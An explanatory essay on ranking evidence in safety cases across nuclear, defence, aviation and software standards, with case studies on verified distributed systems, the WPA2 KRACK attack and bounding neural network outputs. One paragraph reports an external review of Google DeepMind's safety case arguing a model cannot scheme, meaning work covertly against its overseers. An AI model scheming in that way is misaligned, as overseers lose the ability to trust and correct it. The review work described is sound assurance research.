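# How evidence is ranked in safety cases: proof and statistics, numbers and judgement, direct and indirect evidence

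## Safety cases and three ways to sort their evidence

A safety case is a documented argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Companies that build or run reactors, oil platforms, railways and military equipment write safety cases to persuade a regulator or a customer, and developers of AI models have started to write them too. The evidence in most cases is a mix of mathematical proofs, test results, operating records, reviewers' opinions and certificates about how the builders worked. Assurance engineers, who build and check these arguments, commonly prefer proofs to statistics, numbers to judgements, and direct measurement to indirect signs. These are three separate preferences, although engineers sometimes combine them into one ranking with proof at the top and paperwork about process at the bottom.

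The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and legislation made them compulsory in 1965. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) traces their spread to other industries, often after an accident. A chemical plant disaster at Flixborough killed 28 people in 1974. An explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 in 1988, and Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases for offshore oil and gas. Within a decade of that change, reportable offshore accidents in the UK had fallen by more than 75%, though the figure alone does not show how much of the fall was due to safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds cars, healthcare, high-rise buildings and AI systems to the fields that now use safety cases.

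### Claim, argument and evidence

The current British defence standard, the Ministry of Defence's *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems* (2023), defines a safety case as a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for a system's safety. *A Methodology for Safety Case Development* (Bishop and Bloomfield, 1998) gives the other widely used definition, which comes from Adelard, a British safety consultancy that Bloomfield helped to found. It puts the evidence first, defining a safety case as a documented body of evidence that gives a "convincing and valid argument" that the system is "adequately safe".

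The difference between the two definitions matters little. Both limit the conclusion to a given application in a given environment. That limit is needed because a shutdown system that is quick enough for one plant may be too slow for another where the temperature climbs faster. A later wording in Adelard's *ASCAD Manual* extends the argument over the system's lifetime.

A claim is a statement about the system, either true or false, that the case is meant to establish. Adelard's *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)* includes the example "Unit testing is complete"; "the system is adequately safe during shutdown" is a much broader claim. People writing a case break the broad claims into smaller ones until each is narrow enough for some piece of evidence to bear on it.

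Evidence is the material a claim rests on, such as a test report or a log of failures. In the NASA paper *Towards a Coherent View of Evidence in Safety Assurance*, McCardel, Holloway and colleagues (2023) insist that evidence is always evidence *of* something. Their example is a rock on the floor beyond a broken window. The rock is evidence about the window for someone who wants to know what broke it, and about the floor for someone who wants to know what scratched it. It bears on the window only if it was not already lying there when the window broke, and people may not share that belief.

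The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. It was the last of the three parts to become explicit. Rushby dates the change to the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American reactor design that relied more on computers, including for the safety-critical shutdown system. Engineers had no good way to fit computers into the usual narrative about a plant's design, so they began to require an explicit argument for how the evidence met the goals. Progress was slow. Wilson, Kelly and McDermid studied industrial safety cases in 1995 and reported that they always had to annotate and cross-reference the documents to extract the argument.

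A safety case may contain proofs, but nobody expects the argument as a whole to be one. Testers cannot try every path through even a moderately sized program, as Rushby notes, and engineers never know everything about a system and its surroundings. Somebody therefore still has to judge whether the safety case is good enough.

### Who writes the case and who judges it

In UK defence, the contractor who supplies the system usually writes the safety case, and an independent safety auditor, whom the Ministry of Defence may appoint from a separate organisation, examines the work. Under the ministry's standard, only an "accountable person", someone with executive authority over safety decisions, can judge that the remaining risk is tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable. ASEMS's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), the ministry's guidance for project teams, states that the ministry's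 own project owns the case even when a contractor writes it. It also instructs teams to keep trying to refute the case throughout the system's life, and it accepts "not safe enough" as a legitimate conclusion.

Civil nuclear plants must satisfy an outside regulator, which can be expensive. Bishop and Bloomfield cite the computer-based protection system at the Darlington reactor in Canada. Assessing its software took around 50 person-years, probably more than writing it had taken, and the delay to the reactor's start-up cost many millions of dollars in lost income. A builder who knows in advance which kinds of evidence an assessor will find convincing can avoid much of this expense.

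Developers of AI models write their own safety cases, and outside review is still experimental. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the ability to scheme, that is, to work covertly against the people in charge of it. The reviewers found important gaps in the case when they held it to the standard of rigour needed for a deployment decision. They attributed the gaps more to the state of the field than to the company. They also gave the usual argument for outside review, that a developer has an interest in the answer and that people building a case tend to see what confirms it.

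### Four pieces of evidence for one shutdown system

Suppose a plant becomes dangerous when its temperature passes 500 degrees, and a protection system must then shut it down. *The future of goal-based assurance cases* (Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra, 2004) uses this requirement as an example of a safety property. To add some detail, suppose several sensors send temperature readings to a computer, which sends a shutdown signal whenever any two readings exceed the limit. The system's builders offer four things to support the claim that it shuts the plant down when the temperature passes 500 degrees.

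They have a proof, by logic alone, that the program meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. It shows that for every possible combination of readings, the program produces the signal when two are above the limit. They also have an estimate of the probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that a protection system fails when the plant needs it. To make this estimate, testers presented the installed system with thousands of randomly chosen temperature histories that called for a shutdown and counted the times when none came. An experienced engineer outside the team read the design and reported that it was sound. Finally, they have an assessor's certificate that the developers followed a recognised standard for safety-critical software.

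**Deterministic and statistical.** Deterministic evidence uses fixed rules to show whether a claim is true or false, given stated assumptions. The proof is deterministic. Bishop and colleagues also count exhaustive testing, analysis of how long a program takes to run, and the single-fault criterion, which checks that no single failure can defeat the system. Statistical evidence, which Bishop and colleagues call "probabilistic", comes from a sample of tests or uses and supports a claim about how often something happens. The failure rate is statistical because another batch of random tests might give a slightly different count. The expert's report and the certificate fit neither description.

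The proof and the failure rate also support slightly different claims, the first that something is always true and the second that, for example, there is no more than one failure in a thousand demands. In their 1998 paper, Bishop and Bloomfield said that the choice of argument depends on the kind of claim and the available evidence. They expected statistical arguments for reliability, and thought that a claim about how easy a system is to maintain might have to rest on adherence to codes of practice.

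**Quantitative and qualitative.** Quantitative evidence gives a number that bears on the claim, such as the failure rate. Qualitative evidence gives a judgement or a description, such as the engineer's report or the certificate. The proof is hard to place because its result is a plain yes. But other deterministic evidence does produce numbers. For example, an analysis of running time might establish, without sampling, that the program always responds within 40 milliseconds.

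**Direct evidence** comes from observing the claimed property in the system itself. **Indirect evidence** is about something else, from which an assessor must infer the property. Writers on safety also use "direct" in several other senses. The random tests are direct evidence if they exercised the real equipment under realistic conditions. The engineer's report is indirect because she inferred the system's behaviour from documents.

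The certificate is even less direct evidence that the plant will shut down. It is process evidence, which concerns how the system was built and who built it, and getting from there to a conclusion about the system itself takes several steps. McCardel and colleagues set out these steps for aircraft software that assessors have found to meet DO-178C, the main guideline for such software. To conclude that the software satisfies its requirements, one must also believe that the assessors were qualified, that this kind of assessment is enough to show that the developers met the guideline's objectives, and that meeting those objectives ensures adequate quality. Even if all of this holds, McCardel and colleagues call the conclusion only "very likely". They add that software built to DO-178C has an excellent safety record, although people sometimes find defects in it.

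| Evidence for the shutdown claim | Deterministic or statistical | Quantitative or qualitative | Direct or indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of the code | Deterministic | Neither: a yes-or-no result | Indirect: about the code, not the plant |
| Failure rate from random tests | Statistical | Quantitative | Direct, if the tests used the real system |
| Expert review | Neither | Qualitative | Indirect |
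| Certificate for the development process | Neither | Qualitative | Indirect |

Evidence can change in one column without changing in the others. If the testers had used a simulator instead of the installed system, their failure rate would still be statistical and quantitative, but it would be indirect. An operator's written account of watching the plant shut down during a trial would be direct and qualitative. The percentage of the development team with a safety qualification is quantitative but very indirect.

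The proof shows the separation most clearly. Suppose it uses a simplified model in which every sensor reports the true temperature instantly. The result is deterministic and, as a claim about the model, beyond dispute. But real sensors lag and drift, so applying the result to the real plant requires an inference that the plant resembles the model closely enough, and the proof does not support that inference. A proof about the program itself is, however, direct evidence for the narrower claim that the program meets its specification. How direct a piece of evidence is therefore depends on the claim.

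A failure rate measured in testing can also depend on a hidden inference, because testers usually rely on an automatic checker, called a test oracle, to decide whether each outcome was correct. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) consider an oracle that engineers had validated thoroughly, but against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, the validation doesn't show whether the oracle judges the changed parts correctly.

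### The preference as Adelard's engineers stated it

The best-known wording of the preference is in the 2004 paper. Bishop and colleagues warn that sweeping generalisations are hard to make, then write that "we prefer (all things being equal) deterministic arguments to probabilistic to qualitative ones". The 1998 paper included the same three types but did not rank them.

"All things being equal" limits the preference to cases where a proof and a statistical test address the same claim about the same system, with equal care and equally believable assumptions. Engineers seldom get to make that comparison. In the shutdown example, the proof covers every input but only the code, while the tests cover the whole chain from sensor to shutdown but only for the temperature histories that the testers drew. Because other things are not equal there, the preference doesn't establish which of the two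 should count for more.

The paper immediately adds the other qualification: "the key idea here is that separating arguments is very important". Elsewhere its authors complain that the link between evidence and claim in software safety cases is often tenuous, and say that setting out the structure helps to expose this. The 1998 paper gives another reason, which is that two independent arguments for one claim can tolerate a flaw in either of them. If the testers drew their temperature histories from the wrong kind of plant, the failure rate is no longer good evidence but the proof is unaffected. An assessor can see this only if the safety case keeps the two arguments apart. If the case merges all its evidence into a general impression of quality, nobody can tell how much support the mistake has removed.

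If the 2004 ordering is read as a single ranking, it mixes the three pairs. The step from deterministic down to probabilistic concerns how a conclusion follows from the evidence. The step from probabilistic down to qualitative goes from numbers to judgement, but qualitative evidence is also indirect by definition. Bishop and colleagues define it as compliance with rules that have an "indirect link" to the property of interest, and their examples are quality standards and the skills of staff. The operator's eyewitness account of a shutdown therefore has no place in the ranking. The proof about idealised sensors ranks at the top, above tests of the real equipment, although the tests are more direct evidence.

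*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) classes an argument from adherence to recognised standards as deductive, which sounds like the highest rank, but Bishop and colleagues rank compliance with standards lowest. Both descriptions are defensible. If whatever meets the standard is safe, and this system meets it, then it follows that the system is safe. All the doubt is about whether everything that meets the standard is in fact safe. An assessor who sees only the word "deductive" therefore learns very little about how far to trust the conclusion.

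Each of the three preferences has a simple intuition behind it. A proof covers every case within its assumptions, including odd combinations of readings that no tester would think to try, and anyone who doubts it can check the steps, whereas a sample always leaves cases untried. A number can be compared with a target. If the plant needs a system that fails less than once in a thousand demands, an estimated failure rate either meets that target or misses it, but two reviewers who both call a design "sound" may be applying quite different standards. Directness matters because every inference between the evidence and the claim could be wrong, and someone who watched a system shut down safely needs far fewer inferences to conclude that it did so than someone who has only its certificate.

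## How standards and regulators rank evidence

Bishop and colleagues, writing as consultants, could state a preference and then qualify it. Standards writers have been more reluctant to rank evidence, perhaps because contractors and regulators have to apply their words to real systems. British defence officials ranked evidence by importance only in optional guidance. Nuclear regulators require several kinds of evidence at once and treat failure statistics as a supplement to them. The main standards for aircraft and industrial software rely largely on process evidence, which Bishop and colleagues rank last.

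### British defence standards

The British began by prescribing methods. The Ministry of Defence's *Requirements for Safety Related Software in Defence Equipment* (1997), known as Def Stan 00-55, heavily emphasised formal techniques, which use mathematics and logic to specify and check programs. *Software Safety Arguments*, by Weaver, McDermid and Kelly, describes the approach that most software standards shared at the time. Each standard set out development processes for each level of criticality, and developers showed that their software was fit for use mainly by appealing to the standard, with test results and other evidence in support.

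A rule that developers must use formal techniques can produce two kinds of evidence, depending on what the assessor checks. An assessor who reads the proof has deterministic evidence about the program, but one who only confirms that the developers used an approved technique has process evidence, even though the technique was mathematical.

In January 2005, the ministry released a new issue of Def Stan 00-56, its general safety standard. Hamilton explains in *A New Concept in Defence Safety Standards* that the ministry stopped mandating specific processes and instead asked suppliers to justify their systems with explicit arguments and compelling evidence. This gave suppliers more flexibility, especially with commercial off-the-shelf products, since a supplier can hardly apply a prescribed method to software that another company has already finished. The ministry declared Def Stan 00-55 obsolete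 that April.

The next issue of Def Stan 00-56, which the Ministry of Defence published in 2007, requires contractors to provide "objective evidence" where possible. They must also provide "diverse evidence", so that an error or uncertainty in one item does not compromise the whole argument, and agree with the ministry how they will do so. The standard doesn't define "objective" or "diverse". "Objective" presumably excludes bare opinion, but it need not mean numerical. For example, a log showing that the plant shut down when an operator heated a sensor is objective, although it contains no failure rate.

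The amount and quality of evidence a contractor must provide depend on the risk, the complexity of the system and how unfamiliar the circumstances are. For a requirement meant to reduce risk, they also depend on how much risk the requirement removes. For example, if an interlock removes most of the danger from a missile launcher, the contractor needs much stronger evidence for the interlock than for a warning label on the launcher.

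The order of importance appears in Part 2 of the standard, which is guidance that contractors need not follow. The mandatory rule about diversity can conflict with this order. Suppose a contractor submits three proofs that the shutdown program from the earlier example meets its specification. Each proof belongs at the top of Bishop and colleagues' ranking, but a single mistake in the specification would undermine all three. An experienced engineer's review of the specification would probably strengthen the case more than a fourth proof, although reviews rank lower.

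Project teams found the new approach hard to apply. In *An Overview of the SoBP for Software*, Menon, Hawkins and colleagues mention that officials struggled to determine whether the engine control and cockpit display software of the Chinook Mark 3 helicopter was safe. The ministry asked their group to write more detailed guidance. Their criteria for good evidence apply to every type. Evidence should be trustworthy, applicable to the requirement and sufficiently diverse, and reviewers should be able to see how the developers gathered it. Developers should also search for counter-evidence and assess its effect on the argument.

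The guidance uses the term "assurance deficit" for any uncertainty or missing information that reduces confidence in a claim. Developers may leave a deficit in place if the cost of removing it would be out of proportion to the benefit, so cost is a legitimate consideration in choosing evidence. For example, a proof might give more confidence than a review but not be worth the cost if the review has already removed most of the doubt about a minor function.

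The Ministry of Defence eventually re-issued Def Stan 00-55. *Re-Issuing Def Stan 00-55* (2014) reports that several attempts to give the ministry's suppliers usable software guidance under the general standard had failed, and that the obsolete document was still among the most frequently downloaded defence standards. In the re-issued version, the ministry uses "design integrity" to determine whether programmable parts of a system are fit for purpose.

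The current issue of Def Stan 00-56 keeps the 2007 definition of a safety case. In its introduction, the Ministry of Defence cites guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive under which a contractor may show that risk is as low as reasonably practicable by following up-to-date codes, standards and established good practice. This applies where the risk to society is broadly acceptable and no person or group faces a relatively high risk. For more serious risks, contractors also need risk reduction measures.

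The Ministry of Defence's advice to its own project teams is similarly permissive. ASEMS lists "factual, historical, analytical, test and judgmental information" as possible contents of a safety case. If a civilian authority or another country has already approved a system against a well-known standard, a team may argue for fewer independent tests and trials. The only clear preference is for written evidence over verbal testimony, because common law gives written evidence more weight. The ministry accepts targets expressed in numbers or words, and advises teams to use numerical values "with caution".

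### The objection that ranking counts a merit twice

Menon, Hawkins and McDermid, who helped write the software guidance, criticised the idea of a ranking in a separate paper in 2009. They argued that a ranking partly reflects its user's preferences, and pointed out that an assessor who uses one can easily count the same merit twice.

Proofs rank above tests largely because they cover every input. If an assessor gives the proof of the shutdown program extra weight for being a proof, and then more for covering every input, the same advantage is counted twice and the tests look weaker by comparison than they are.

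Menon, Hawkins and McDermid preferred to judge the strength of evidence by its replicability, trustworthiness, scope, coverage and independence. For the random tests of the shutdown system, an assessor might ask whether another team could repeat them and whether the testers and their tools were reliable. The assessor would also ask how much of the claim the tests address, how much of the range of possible temperature histories they included, and whether they share an assumption with the other evidence. A proof that a beginner produced with an unreliable tool would rate poorly on trustworthiness, but the assessor could not learn that from its place in a ranking.

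Under this approach, two assessors can agree on all the qualities and still weigh them differently, which is a problem for a supplier who has to price the work before signing a contract. Reinhardt (2013), in *Safety Assurance of Aviation Systems*, studied Australian military aircraft projects and found that weaknesses in assurance methods had contributed to delays and to the retention of risk. He argued that a standard succeeds partly by making clear to suppliers what evidence they must deliver. His own framework sets levels of assurance in advance but judges evidence by its attributes and by how tolerable its limitations are. Other engineers reviewed the framework and he tried it against historical data, but he could not evaluate it on an actual project.

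### Nuclear regulators put the deterministic case first

From about 1992, representatives of the Canadian, French, British and American nuclear regulators met to work out what they could all ask for in a safety case for reactor software. According to Nuclear Engineering International's summary of their joint report, all four recognised the "fundamental importance" of a deterministic case. They also generally recognised that probabilistic analysis adds something where it is achievable, but the weight they gave it varied by country.

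The nuclear regulators' deterministic case is broader than the one Bishop and colleagues prefer, because it includes much more than proofs and exhaustive tests. It also relies on design principles, recognised standards, competent staff, a structured development process, and testing and analysis of the code. According to the same article, regulators had no acceptable technique for measuring the integrity of software numerically, so they had to base their judgement "principally on qualitative" elements. Qualitative evidence was therefore part of the main case, which failure statistics supplemented.

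*Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, is the fullest current statement of the nuclear approach. Regulators and their technical advisers from nine countries wrote it. It has no legal force of its own, but it separates the requirements all members agree on from the practices only most of them support.

The task force unanimously requires a plan for showing safety to consider three types of evidence, about the quality of the development process, the adequacy of the product and the competence of the staff. It does not rank them, but it calls evidence about the code "invaluable" because the code is the most accurate available description of how the software behaves. However, it also holds that testing the finished code is not enough, because the quality of the specification and design work has an important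 effect on the result.

Compliance with rules or standards often fails to show convincingly that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Evidence of many different kinds can also fail to show this if the pieces are unrelated, which qualifies the British demand for diversity. For example, a certificate for the developers, a proof about one module and a good operating record from another plant might all be sound without showing that the system will shut down a particular reactor in time. The task force therefore wants each item tied to a specific claim, and it requires licensees to take account of any evidence that could negate their claims.

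#### What the task force asks of proofs

A licensee who wants credit for a formal method must identify the specific evidence the method produced and what that evidence contributes to the safety case. The licensee must also document the method's limitations and show that someone has already used it successfully on a comparable application.

All the technical staff involved must be able to understand the notation used for the requirements, because engineers from several disciplines have to check what the software is supposed to do. If only the logicians can read the specification, the people who know the reactor may miss an error in it. Even a correct proof of the code leaves out much of what the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software wants to see, because safety also depends on how people install, calibrate, operate and maintain the system throughout its life.

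#### What it asks of statistics

The task force's chapter on software reliability applies only where the system has a numerical target, which usually comes from the plant's risk analysis. The task force accepts that nobody can measure a computer-based system's actual reliability precisely. It notes that most estimates come from expert judgement based on operating experience or good engineering practice.

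Statistical testing offers better evidence than this. To support a claim that the software fails no more than once in 10,000 demands, with 99% confidence, testers need about 50,000 representative tests without a failure. The task force calls such testing "an important reliability demonstration", but recommends it only "where practicable", largely because of the work involved. The test data must resemble what the plant would do in an accident, and producing them may require a simulator that itself needs validation. Running the tests and analysing the results also take time.

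The task force advises "extreme caution" about any claim of a failure probability below one in 10,000. A licensee also may not reach that figure by combining four poor systems that each fail once in ten demands. Multiplying the four probabilities gives one in 10,000, but that result is valid only if the failures are independent, and separately written programs can fail on the same difficult input. The task force wants software of the highest possible quality in each system, even when another system backs it up.

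The task force is more flexible about systems of lower importance, such as many plant controls. If a supplier has little information about how existing software was developed, functional tests and an adequate operating record can sometimes make up for the gap. Evidence about the product then substitutes for missing evidence about the process, as Bishop and colleagues' ranking would suggest. Regulators expect much more evidence of both kinds for the protection systems that shut a reactor down.

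### Standards that rest mainly on process

DO-178C assigns aircraft software to levels by the consequences of its failure. Developers of the most critical software must meet more objectives for planning, review and testing, and must have independent people check more of the work. The US Federal Aviation Administration accepts conformance as a way to show compliance with its airworthiness rules. DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any level, so a developer who conforms to it has not made a numerical claim about the software.

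IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, starts from failure rates. Engineers work out how reliable a safety function has to be and assign it one of four safety integrity levels, each of which corresponds to a range of failure probabilities. For software, the standard then recommends techniques for each level, which become more demanding as the level rises. These techniques include formal methods, modular design and defensive programming, in which the code checks for conditions that should never occur.

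Standards let developers meet a required failure rate for software by following a list of methods, partly because software fails differently from hardware. Hardware components wear out or break at random, and engineers can estimate how often from records of similar components. Software fails because somebody made a mistake in the specification, the design or the code, and the failure recurs under the same conditions until somebody corrects the mistake. New software has no history from which to estimate how many such mistakes remain or how often real conditions will trigger them.

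Testers could try to measure the failure rate directly, but a target ten times stricter needs roughly ten times as many failure-free tests. A target of one failure in 100,000 demands would take around half a million. Those tests also come late, when the software is finished and expensive to change. A developer can plan to use prescribed methods from the first day, and an assessor can check during development that the developer is using them.

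The last step, from methods to a failure rate, is a judgement. The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software describes it as qualitative assessment, in which experts decide what reliability a developer may claim after following the defined requirements. The result is a probability, so it looks like statistical evidence, but nobody counted failures to obtain it. An assessor who ranks numbers above judgements should therefore check where a number came from before ranking it higher.

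The task force itself seems uneasy about this step. It writes that the quality of software "can neither be quantified, nor tailored to demand", yet it recommends graded requirements for software with a reliability target, and gives an example with four levels from one failure in ten demands to one in 10,000. The two positions are compatible if the grades only determine how much care and checking the software needs, but not if a developer treats a grade as a measurement of how often the software will fail.

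Assessors who accept only process evidence can also exclude good products. Standish, who worked on this problem with the British defence laboratory Dstl, warned in *Enhancing Current Software Safety Assurance Practice to Increase System Mission Effectiveness* that a project may then lose technical solutions that it could otherwise have used. For example, it might lose a component with years of good service but few development records.

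Standish built a tool that lets decision makers record the characteristics of any kind of evidence, see how confidence builds across different combinations, and account for cost and time. After applying it to several defence case studies, he concluded that diverse evidence can achieve as much compliance as a full process-based approach. This is a good argument for letting suppliers choose their route, but a weaker one about safety, because he measured compliance with standards, and engineers have little compelling evidence of how well those standards work.

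### Guidance for AI

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software considers that its positions still apply to AI, including machine learning, proposed for use in nuclear plants. Some of these positions would be hard to satisfy. Evidence about the code is valuable for conventional software because the code determines what the program does. In a neural network, most of the behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers learned during training, and the surrounding code reveals little about it.

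The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) deals with the developers of the most capable models. Signatories agree to estimate the probability and severity of serious, large-scale harms. They may give the estimate in numbers, words or both, and the code does not rank a percentage above a word such as "moderate". Accepting either is easier to defend for these harms than for a shutdown system. Many of them have never happened, so there are no failures to count, and a developer's percentage would often come from expert judgement too.

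## Proof: what it establishes and what it assumes

Proof ranks first mainly because it covers every input in its scope. It also needs no record of past failures, which makes it attractive for claims about events that have never happened and should never happen.

Suppose the shutdown program from the earlier example reads three temperature sensors, each of which can report any of 4,096 values. That gives about 69 billion combinations. If a programming mistake makes the program fail on exactly one combination, 50,000 random tests have less than a one-in-a-million chance of including it.

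An analyst can prove the program correct without working through all 69 billion combinations. The first step is to show from the code that the program uses each reading only to check whether it is above the limit. That leaves eight cases, and in four of them at least two readings are too high. If the program sends the shutdown signal in all four, it does so for every dangerous combination. The mistake that affects a single combination would make the first step fail, because the program's behaviour would then depend on something other than whether each reading is above the limit.

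### Four ways to cover every case

Bishop and colleagues list four kinds of deterministic evidence. All four have this breadth, but they achieve it in different ways and depend on different assumptions.

Def Stan 00-55 originally emphasised formal proof, in which engineers write the specification in a logical language and show step by step that the code satisfies it. A computer program now usually checks the steps, because proofs about software are long and tedious and human readers miss errors.

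Worst-case timing analysis sets an upper limit on how long a program takes. If reading one sensor takes at most 6 milliseconds and everything else takes at most 10, a program that reads three sensors in turn always finishes within 28. The analyst must know how many times each loop can run and have an accurate model of the processor. Modern processors are hard to model because an instruction can take many times longer when its data is not in fast memory. Analysts can assume the slow case throughout, but the limit may then be too high to be useful.

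Exhaustive testing tries every input. At a million tests a second, the 69 billion combinations would take about 19 hours. The tests run the real program on the real processor, so they don't depend on a model of either. But if the program also compares each set of readings with the previous set, there are 69 billion times as many cases, and testing them all at the same speed would take about 150 million years.

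To apply the single-fault criterion, engineers list the components, suppose that each fails in turn, and check that the system still does its job. If any two of three sensors can trigger a shutdown, the plant stays protected when one sensor sticks at a low reading. American aviation rules similarly require that no single failure cause a catastrophe (Rushby 2017, *Assurance and Assurance Cases*). The analysis covers only what is on the engineers' list, so its conclusion may be wrong if nobody noticed that all three sensors share a power supply.

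### What lies outside the theorem

These results all have the same logical form. Let A stand for the assumptions, X for the set of inputs, f for the program and P for the property:

A ⇒ for every x in X, P(x, f(x))

The proof establishes that if the assumptions A hold, the program's output has the property P for every input in the set X. It does not establish that A is true, that X contains every input the system will receive, or that P is the property anybody needs.

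Rushby divides the task of assuring a system into four claims. The requirements must match what the customer intends, and the assumptions must describe the world correctly. Given those assumptions, the specification must satisfy the requirements and the program must satisfy the specification. Logic can help with the specification and the program, because engineers can write both in a formal language. They cannot write a customer's intentions or the state of the world that way, so they need other evidence for the first two claims, such as interviews and measurements.

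The specification can be wrong. If someone typed 550 degrees instead of 500, a program that waits until 550 to send the shutdown signal still satisfies the specification. The specification can also omit something, such as how long the signal must last for the valves to close.

The model of the hardware and surroundings can also be wrong, as with the idealised sensors described earlier. Even a proof about code usually assumes that the processor behaves as its manual describes and that the memory keeps what the program stores.

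The proof tool may contain bugs, so Rushby wants a separate argument for trusting its results. Even a bug-free tool gives worthless results if the assumptions contradict each other, because any conclusion follows from a contradiction. If one engineer assumes that a valve closes within two seconds and another that it takes at least three, the tool will accept a proof that the plant never overheats and also a proof that it always does. An assessor can express the remaining doubt as a probability that the program is free of faults, but the proof does not provide that probability.

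### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) investigated how such assumptions fail in practice. They studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. Each keeps copies of data on several computers so the service can continue if one crashes. These programs are hard to write because messages between the computers may arrive late, twice or not at all.

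The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote test cases and used a fuzzer, a tool that disrupts the environment a program runs in. The fuzzer reordered and duplicated network messages, interrupted disk operations and produced false system errors.

They found 16 bugs. Eleven were in the shim layer, their term for the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications and three in verification tools. The proofs covered the protocols, the rules for keeping the copies consistent, which were the difficult part. The team found no bugs in the protocols, although it searched specifically for them during more than eight months of work.

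The team then built a kit for testing the boundary between verified and unverified parts. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs, including most of the examples below.

| What went wrong | Assumption that failed | Does the kit detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Verdi server crashed on a partly delivered request | The operating system hands over a whole request at once | Yes |
| Chapar replaced new data with old | The network never delivers a message twice | Yes |
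| Verdi lost data in a crash | No crash happens between erasing the old backup and writing the new one | Yes |
| Verdi server crashed when another server was far behind | The program never runs out of stack memory | No |
| IronFleet's specification allowed a request to take effect twice | The specification includes everything users rely on | Yes |
| IronFleet's build tool approved incorrect programs | The tool notices when the prover crashes | Yes |
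| A check in a Chapar client could never fail | The check examines the right value | No |

An omission in a specification can easily escape notice. IronFleet's specification did not require the program to remove duplicate requests, although the program did so. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this function by changing seven lines, and the verifier still accepted the program. The developers replied that they had known about the omission and that their definition of correct behaviour did not include handling each request exactly once. Users would probably want that guarantee for requests such as payments, which could otherwise go through twice.

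IronFleet's build tool had a more basic fault. It stopped reading the prover's output after the first message, so it missed a later message that the prover had crashed. It then approved any program, even one that asserted an obvious falsehood.

Testing could therefore have caught most of these bugs. But the researchers designed the kit after finding them, so its score does not show how many bugs engineers would have caught in advance.

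For comparison, the team sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs and found 12 protocol bugs among 555. They warn against comparing the totals, since those systems had far more features and users. In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Jones (2017) objected that a comparison with ordinary unverified systems cannot show which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources.

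Still, there is good reason to expect proof to help where engineers apply it. In ordinary software, one programming mistake is enough to cause a failure. A verified part can violate its proved property only if the specification or the verifier also contains a mistake that hides the one in the code.

Many systems have only a proved or formally specified design, which programmers then turn into code by hand. Verdi's protocol, Raft, is a common example. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* reports bugs in programs based on Raft, even though Raft has a formal specification, and notes that the specification covers only the core of the protocol. Antithesis sells software testing, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but Fonseca and colleagues reached a similar one.

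### A proved handshake and a broken network

In 2017, researchers broke the security of WPA2, the standard then used by nearly all modern Wi-Fi networks, without contradicting any of the proofs about it. When a phone joins a WPA2 network, it exchanges four messages with the router, called a handshake, to agree on a fresh encryption key. The phone installs the key when it receives the third message. It then encrypts each packet of data with a stream of random-looking digits generated from the key and a packet number. This is secure only if the phone never uses the same packet number twice with the same key.

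Cryptography Engineering's *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) describes two sets of proofs. One group of researchers proved in 2005 that the handshake produced a secret key even if an attacker tampered with the messages. Others had proved that the encryption was secure as long as packet numbers never repeated. Apparently nobody had looked closely at the two parts together.

*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef, 2017) presents the attack, which Vanhoef developed with Frank Piessens. The attacker blocks the phone's reply to the third message. When the router gets no reply, it sends the message again, and the phone reinstalls the same key and resets its packet number. The phone then encrypts new data with a stream it has already used. An attacker who can guess the contents of one packet can work out the stream and read another packet encrypted with it.

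The encryption proof explicitly assumed that packet numbers never repeat under one key, and that assumption failed. The handshake proof did not model when a device installs a key, so it couldn't guarantee that the assumption would hold.

A test that blocked the phone's reply and then checked the packet numbers would have revealed the flaw. Ordinary tests check that devices can connect and exchange data, and devices can still do both after reinstalling a key. Vanhoef found the flaw while reading an operating system's code and wondering what would happen if it called a certain function twice. Expert review usually ranks below both proof and testing, but in this case it found a flaw that both had missed for more than a decade.

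Proof became useful again once people knew what a model had to include. In *Release the Kraken*, Vanhoef and Piessens (2018) showed that attackers could still make devices reinstall some keys after the first fixes, and called for a formal model of the standard. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger later built the first model detailed enough to reveal the original attack, in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*. Until then, no formal argument had shown that the patches worked. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, which helps explain the delay.

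### Bounding the outputs of a neural network

A neural network performs ordinary arithmetic, so an analyst can calculate limits on its outputs even though it has no readable rules to follow. A common property to prove is local robustness, which means that no small change to a particular input changes the network's answer. For an image, "small" might mean that every pixel's brightness changes by at most 2 steps out of 255.

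For example, a tiny network might have the inputs 1.0 and 0.5, each of which can vary by 0.1 in either direction. One neuron adds the inputs, and another subtracts the second from the first. Both neurons replace negative results with zero, though neither result can be negative here. The network outputs the sum minus the difference.

- The sum lies between 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 and 1.1 + 0.6 = 1.7.
- The difference lies between 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and 1.1 − 0.4 = 0.7.
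- The output therefore lies between 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6 and 1.7 − 0.3 = 1.4.

If the network raises an alarm whenever its output is above 0.5, these three lines prove that it raises one for all of the infinitely many inputs in the range. A larger network needs the same calculation for each layer in turn.

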